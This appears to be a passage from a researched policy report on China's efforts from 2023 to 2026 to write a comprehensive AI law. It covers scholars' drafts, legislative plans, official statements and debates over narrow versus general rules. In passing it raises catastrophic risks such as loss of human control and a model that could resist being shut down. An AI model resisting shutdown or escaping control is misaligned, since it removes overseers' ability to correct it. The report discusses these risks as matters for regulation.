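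Other prominent Chinese scientists work through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University founded the series in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the statement from the fifth meeting, held in London that April. The participants expected people with few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to agree on legally binding capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. They considered delays particularly important for open-weight models because developers cannot recall them.

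The statement concludes that preparing before capabilities emerge "must now be the default posture". Zhang praised nearly the opposite approach in China Daily the same month. Regulators who wait for observable harm have better evidence and are less likely to burden companies over dangers that never appear. Waiting works reasonably well for labels, where an early mistake does limited damage and officials can revise the rule, but it works badly if the first clear evidence is an attack on a power grid.

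It is unconfirmed whether Zhang signed any of the dialogues' five statements. The Tsinghua account names the founders but not the signatories. She is listed as a contributor to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, in a list headed by Zeng and the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The list covers people who supplied content or comments, so it is unclear what she contributed.

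### Whether her position changed

The public record consists of only a few interviews, essays and quotations, many of them in state media, and Zhang's advice to ministries could well be different. In that record, she never retracts an earlier view of AI risk, and none of the statements above describes an AI system escaping human control. By early 2025 Chinese models were competitive with the world's best, as Singer and colleagues note, and China had begun to discuss catastrophic risk more concretely. If Zhang's 2023 explanation was right, her own concern might have grown as well. Her later statements do cover more kinds of AI, but they show a change of view much less clearly, because her remedies are still mostly disclosure, duties for the service provider and compensation for people who suffer harm.

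Official policy explains some of the widening. Her pieces on labels and on companions each explained new government rules. But in September 2025 China also published version 2.0 of its AI safety governance framework, which covers the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that it also discusses loss of human control and suggests "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. According to China Daily, a commentary on the CAC's website listed the long-term survival of humanity among the framework's aims. Zhang's essay seven months later traces China's AI rules from 2022 to 2026 but leaves out the framework, which may be because it isn't a binding regulation. Still, if she were simply following the policy agenda, she would probably have taken up loss of control by then. Her group also put the term "value alignment" into Article 77 eighteen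 months before the framework made it a principle.

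## What became of China's plan for a comprehensive AI law

A comprehensive AI law had been on the government's agenda for nine months when Zhang's group published its draft in March 2024. The State Council's 2023 legislative plan, released on 6 June 2023, included a draft AI law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced State Council Legislative Work Plan 2023*. The news raised expectations of a law. In *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023*, Feng described Beijing as racing the European Union and the United States to regulate AI. As late as May 2024, Zheng Zhifeng, one of Zhang's co-drafters, wrote in the Beihang essays that a unified law seemed about to appear.

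### How the draft law dropped out of the plan

In 2023, the State Council listed the AI law among bills it was only "preparing to submit" (预备提请) to the legislature, rather than those it intended to submit that year. This was a weaker commitment than the headlines suggested. The State Council put the law in the same category in 2024, as National Law Review reported. In its own plan for 2024, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress asked only for research on legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, according to NPC Observer (2024), a website that follows the legislature.

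The State Council dropped the draft AI law from its legislative plan in 2025. *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), the notice that contains the plan, lists 16 bills for submission and 25 more in preparation, but not the AI law. Only a sentence about advancing "legislative work" for the healthy development of AI remains, at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture. The published text is abridged, but it includes all 16 bills for submission. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) describes the law as having failed to advance in priority, which understates its removal from the plan. The plan does not explain the change.

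The legislature's position was steadier. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2025年度立法工作计划* (2025) lists AI among its preparatory projects. The responsible bodies should research and draft these, and the committee will review them "depending on circumstances" (视情). Projects on the list can become law, as did one on activities in Antarctica, which was listed in 2025 and passed in November 2026. But a telecommunications law listed in 2025 was still there a year later, so being on the list gives very little indication of when a law will pass.

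Lawmakers meanwhile added AI provisions to an existing statute, the Cybersecurity Law. The 2025 plan scheduled the revision for its first reading, and the amended law has been in force since January 2026. In China Daily's *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (2025), a spokesman for the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission said the revision was meant to address the challenges AI poses online, promote its orderly development, and strengthen the monitoring and regulation of AI security risks. The process took less than nine months from the final version of the plan, so the legislature can act quickly on AI when the change is small.

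### The promises of 2026

Pressure for a full law returned at the end of 2025, some of it from Zhang's university. Its vice president, Shi Jianzhong, called for progress on AI legislation in a Legal Daily article on 24 December, according to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025). The Standing Committee's leaders approved their 2026 legislative plan in principle the same day. The final version, the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), schedules 19 bills for a first reading and again lists AI as a preparatory project, in wording identical to the previous year's.

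In March 2026, Chinese officials promised only to research AI legislation. On 9 March, the Standing Committee promised in its annual report to strengthen this research, according to Global Times (2026). It had made much the same promise in the previous year's report. On 12 March, the justice minister, He Rong, said that China would speed up the research and ensure both development and security, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).

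The State Council went further on 11 May, when it undertook in its 2026 plan to speed up "comprehensive legislation" (综合性立法) for the healthy development of AI (Legal Daily, *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法*, 2026). The plan also calls for separate rules on data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity, supply chains and important uses of AI. Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng repeated the commitment to comprehensive legislation at a press conference on 27 May, but also spoke of speeding up research on it (CCTV News, 2026).

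The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, then made a more definite commitment. Its spokesman, Jiang Yi, said on 31 July that the agency would speed up the legislative process for the "AI Law" (人工智能法), as TMTPost (2026) reported. Jiang named a single law, whereas "legislation" can mean several texts. On 3 November another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, returned to the looser wording and promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day that China still had no dedicated national AI law.

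The Standing Committee ended its next session on 6 November without passing a comprehensive AI law. According to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), it adopted laws on corruption, public-interest litigation, Antarctica and water, and ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. The AI law was very unlikely to pass before 2027, because the 2026 plan did not schedule it even for the first of the usual three readings. The plan does let the committee take up unlisted bills when the Party leadership's decisions require them, and a bill with political backing can pass within months. The corruption law was scheduled for its first reading in 2026 and passed the same year.

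The government's statements became stronger during 2026, moving from research to comprehensive legislation and, once, to a named law. All of the stronger statements came from the State Council and its ministries. The legislature, which controls the readings of bills, did not change its own plan for AI.

### One law or many narrow rules

In the May 2024 symposium that produced the Beihang essays, the journal's editors wrote that most scholars now favoured speeding up AI legislation. The contributors mainly disagreed over what the law should contain. Zhang argued for a law on the grounds that countries compete in AI through their legal "soft power" as well as their technology, and that global governance needs more Chinese participation. She also wanted the law to set up monitoring, warnings and emergency plans for unforeseeable risks.

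Zheng was more cautious about what a single law could do. He argued that even the Civil Code leaves many questions open, and that AI changes much faster than contracts or property. He wanted the AI law to state what was already settled and deliberately leave gaps for later statutes to fill. Some of those statutes would cover AI's components (data, algorithms and computing power), and others would cover its uses, such as self-driving cars. He gave data property rights as an example of a question the AI law should leave open, because scholars had not agreed on it.

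In July 2024, Wang Hongyu, of the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, told a conference on internet law that courts and officials should start by interpreting existing law, for example on whether developers may train models on copyrighted work. According to a record of the speech in the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024), he said local governments or the State Council could write rules for particular uses. "Small, fast, and nimble" (小快灵) laws would deal with urgent problems, and amendments to the criminal law could deal with serious abuse. He warned against exaggerating the risks and cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which restricted early motor vehicles, as an example of how regulation can hold back an industry. The newsletter's author concluded that no AI law would pass for at least two or three years, which has been correct so far.

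Wang published a longer version of these views in 2026. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) found some new priorities in it but also continuity with the speech.

Other scholars have since made a fuller case for narrow rules. In *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach*, Yao (2026) of Fudan University argues that AI is changing too fast for one comprehensive law. Yao points to Europe's data protection law, which many countries copied. Their versions took three or four years to write, and by then Europe had begun to doubt the original. Yao would rather adjust existing rules, including the filing system for generative AI, through which nearly 800 models had been filed.

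Zhi Zhenfeng works at the same CASS law institute as Zhou Hui, who led the CASS Model Law, but prefers a slower route. Zhi told Legal Daily in July 2026 that a comprehensive law covering every industry tends to become a set of empty principles. In Zhi's view, rules for particular fields can be more precise, while court cases and local experiments provide material for a later national law. Zhi wants legislators to understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how well the present rules work before they write that law. In the same interview, Dai Xin of Peking University favoured legislation focused on a framework for who decides each kind of question and by what procedure.

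Zhang's plan for adjustable grades partly answers Yao but strengthens Zhi's objection. If the law leaves more for regulators to decide, it settles less, and companies would still have to wait for the detailed rules. A light general law would be most useful if it gave regulators new powers.

Supporters of a single AI law also point to the courts. Phoebe Zhang (2026), in *Surge in AI-related court cases*, reports experts' warnings that judges lack a unified framework for a growing number of disputes. In her main example, a financial technology firm in Hangzhou employed a worker to check the accuracy of AI answers, then told him that AI could replace him and offered him a more junior post at lower pay. He refused, and the firm dismissed him. The court ruled for the worker because replacing him to save money was not the "material change in objective circumstances" that the law requires for such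 a dismissal. The case is rather weak support for a new statute, since the court decided it under ordinary employment law. The Supreme People's Court also issued guidelines on AI in September 2026, which is another way to address such questions without waiting for the legislature.

A better argument for a statute comes from two of the 2024 essays. Han Xuzhi notes that the CAC's rules cover AI *services* because its remit as the internet regulator is limited. Zhou Hui adds that the existing rules rank too low to have much scope or many regulatory tools. Both points matter for frontier AI risk. A ministry could quickly write a narrow rule on dangerous models, but the CAC may lack the power to impose it if the danger arises inside a laboratory before there is any public service. Someone can support a single law without wanting strict rules on frontier risk, and the 2024 scholars' draft itself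 excluded research. Still, a statute is the more likely way to give a regulator authority over laboratories.

### Catastrophic risk in a non-binding framework

Officials who spoke about the law mostly discussed other dangers. The challenges Wang Hongyu listed in 2024 were intellectual property, liability, cybersecurity and data protection, and ethics. At the July 2026 press conference, Jiang Yi said that humans must lead AI development and that China should strengthen risk monitoring. But he singled out AI's effects on the economy, employment and income distribution, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*.

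China discussed catastrophic risk in the September 2025 version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance rather than law. Such a framework doesn't need a vote in the legislature, so it is an easy place to raise new risks. It also creates no duties, so no regulator could fine a company under the framework alone for not building one of the circuit breakers recommended in it.

Such documents can become more important in practice. Officials who already treat filing almost as licensing could ask about weapons or loss of control before they accept a filing. In 2024, Geopolitechs expected safety standards to guide companies far more than a vague law would. At the November 2026 press conference, Wang Ruomeng promised safety standards and ethical rules covering AI's "whole life cycle" (全生命周期). That would include training and testing before release, but enforcing the rules only through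 filing would still miss models used only internally.

In 2025, by contrast, the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which encourages faster adoption of AI in virtually every industry up to 2035 and emphasises a flourishing open-source ecosystem. The policy doesn't prevent the government from testing the most capable models first, but it means that by the time a law passes, more organisations will depend on AI and more powerful models may already have been released, with no way to recall them.

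### The Zhejiang University draft

In October 2026 four institutions at or linked to Zhejiang University published another unofficial text, version 1.0 of their expert draft of an AI law. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026) introduces it by asking whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission, how far a provider is responsible for a language model's wrong answers, and how someone whose face appears in an AI-generated video can collect evidence and enforce their rights. Scholars told Caixin that the draft protects users while responding to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms.

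Zhang raised much the same concerns in her draft and her July 2026 interview. A law that solved these problems would help many people. But all three questions concern harm to an identifiable person, and none would become more urgent if a model could design a weapon or resist being shut down.

Sun Xiaoxia, who heads one of the four institutions, set out a broader theory that June in *中国人工智能立法* (Sun, 2026). Sun separates what an AI system can do (能) from its capacity to understand, judge and correct itself (智), and argues that the most dangerous systems are those whose abilities exceed their judgement, because they can act on poor judgement. Sun wants the law to classify AI partly by its capabilities and the maturity of its judgement, and criticises the EU for focusing mainly on where people use it. On that view, the EU approach may regulate simple systems too heavily and highly autonomous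 ones too lightly.

This is closer to frontier risk than the platform rules are, because it makes capability part of the test. Yet Sun also argues that "risk anxiety" should not lead Chinese legislation. Sun writes that people tend to imagine bias, unemployment, loss of privacy and superintelligence all arriving together, although the combination is less likely than any one of them. The point about probability is right, but it does not make any single risk smaller, and someone can worry about loss of control without assuming that the other harms will come too. Sun's practical scheme also sorts AI by field, such as education, medicine, finance and the media, but a general-purpose model can work in all of them.

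### Looking for the influence of the 2024 scholars' draft

The official plans and statements from 2023 to 2026 described here do not mention the scholars' draft. The timing doesn't suggest much influence either. The AI law was on the State Council's plan before Zhang's group published its draft, was still there in the same category two months after publication, and was gone a year later. Scholars may still have persuaded individual officials, but publication did not visibly speed up the process.

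Zhang's May 2024 essay and Wang Hongyu's July 2024 speech both used the slogan that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. Zhang's footnote attributes it to a June 2023 *People's Daily* report on Premier Li Qiang's meeting with German business leaders. As an official, Wang is much more likely to have taken it from a speech by the premier than from a law journal. Wang also shared Zhang's preference for light regulation, but he recommended using existing law and small rules before the general law that she wanted.

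The State Council's 2026 plan is a closer parallel. It combines comprehensive legislation with separate rules for data, computing power and algorithms and for important uses of AI, which is very nearly the arrangement Zheng described in 2024. But Zheng presented data, computing power and algorithms as the standard academic account of modern AI, and noted that the CASS Model Law was also organised around them. Officials could have taken the same division from either draft, from the wider literature or from the way their own ministries divide the work.

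The government has not published a bill, so there are no official articles to compare with the 96 in the scholars' draft. If a bill included the category of "critical AI", that would be stronger evidence of borrowing than any of these general ideas, especially if it copied the draft's four-part definition. The best evidence would be an explanation from the bill's drafters naming the scholars' draft as a source.
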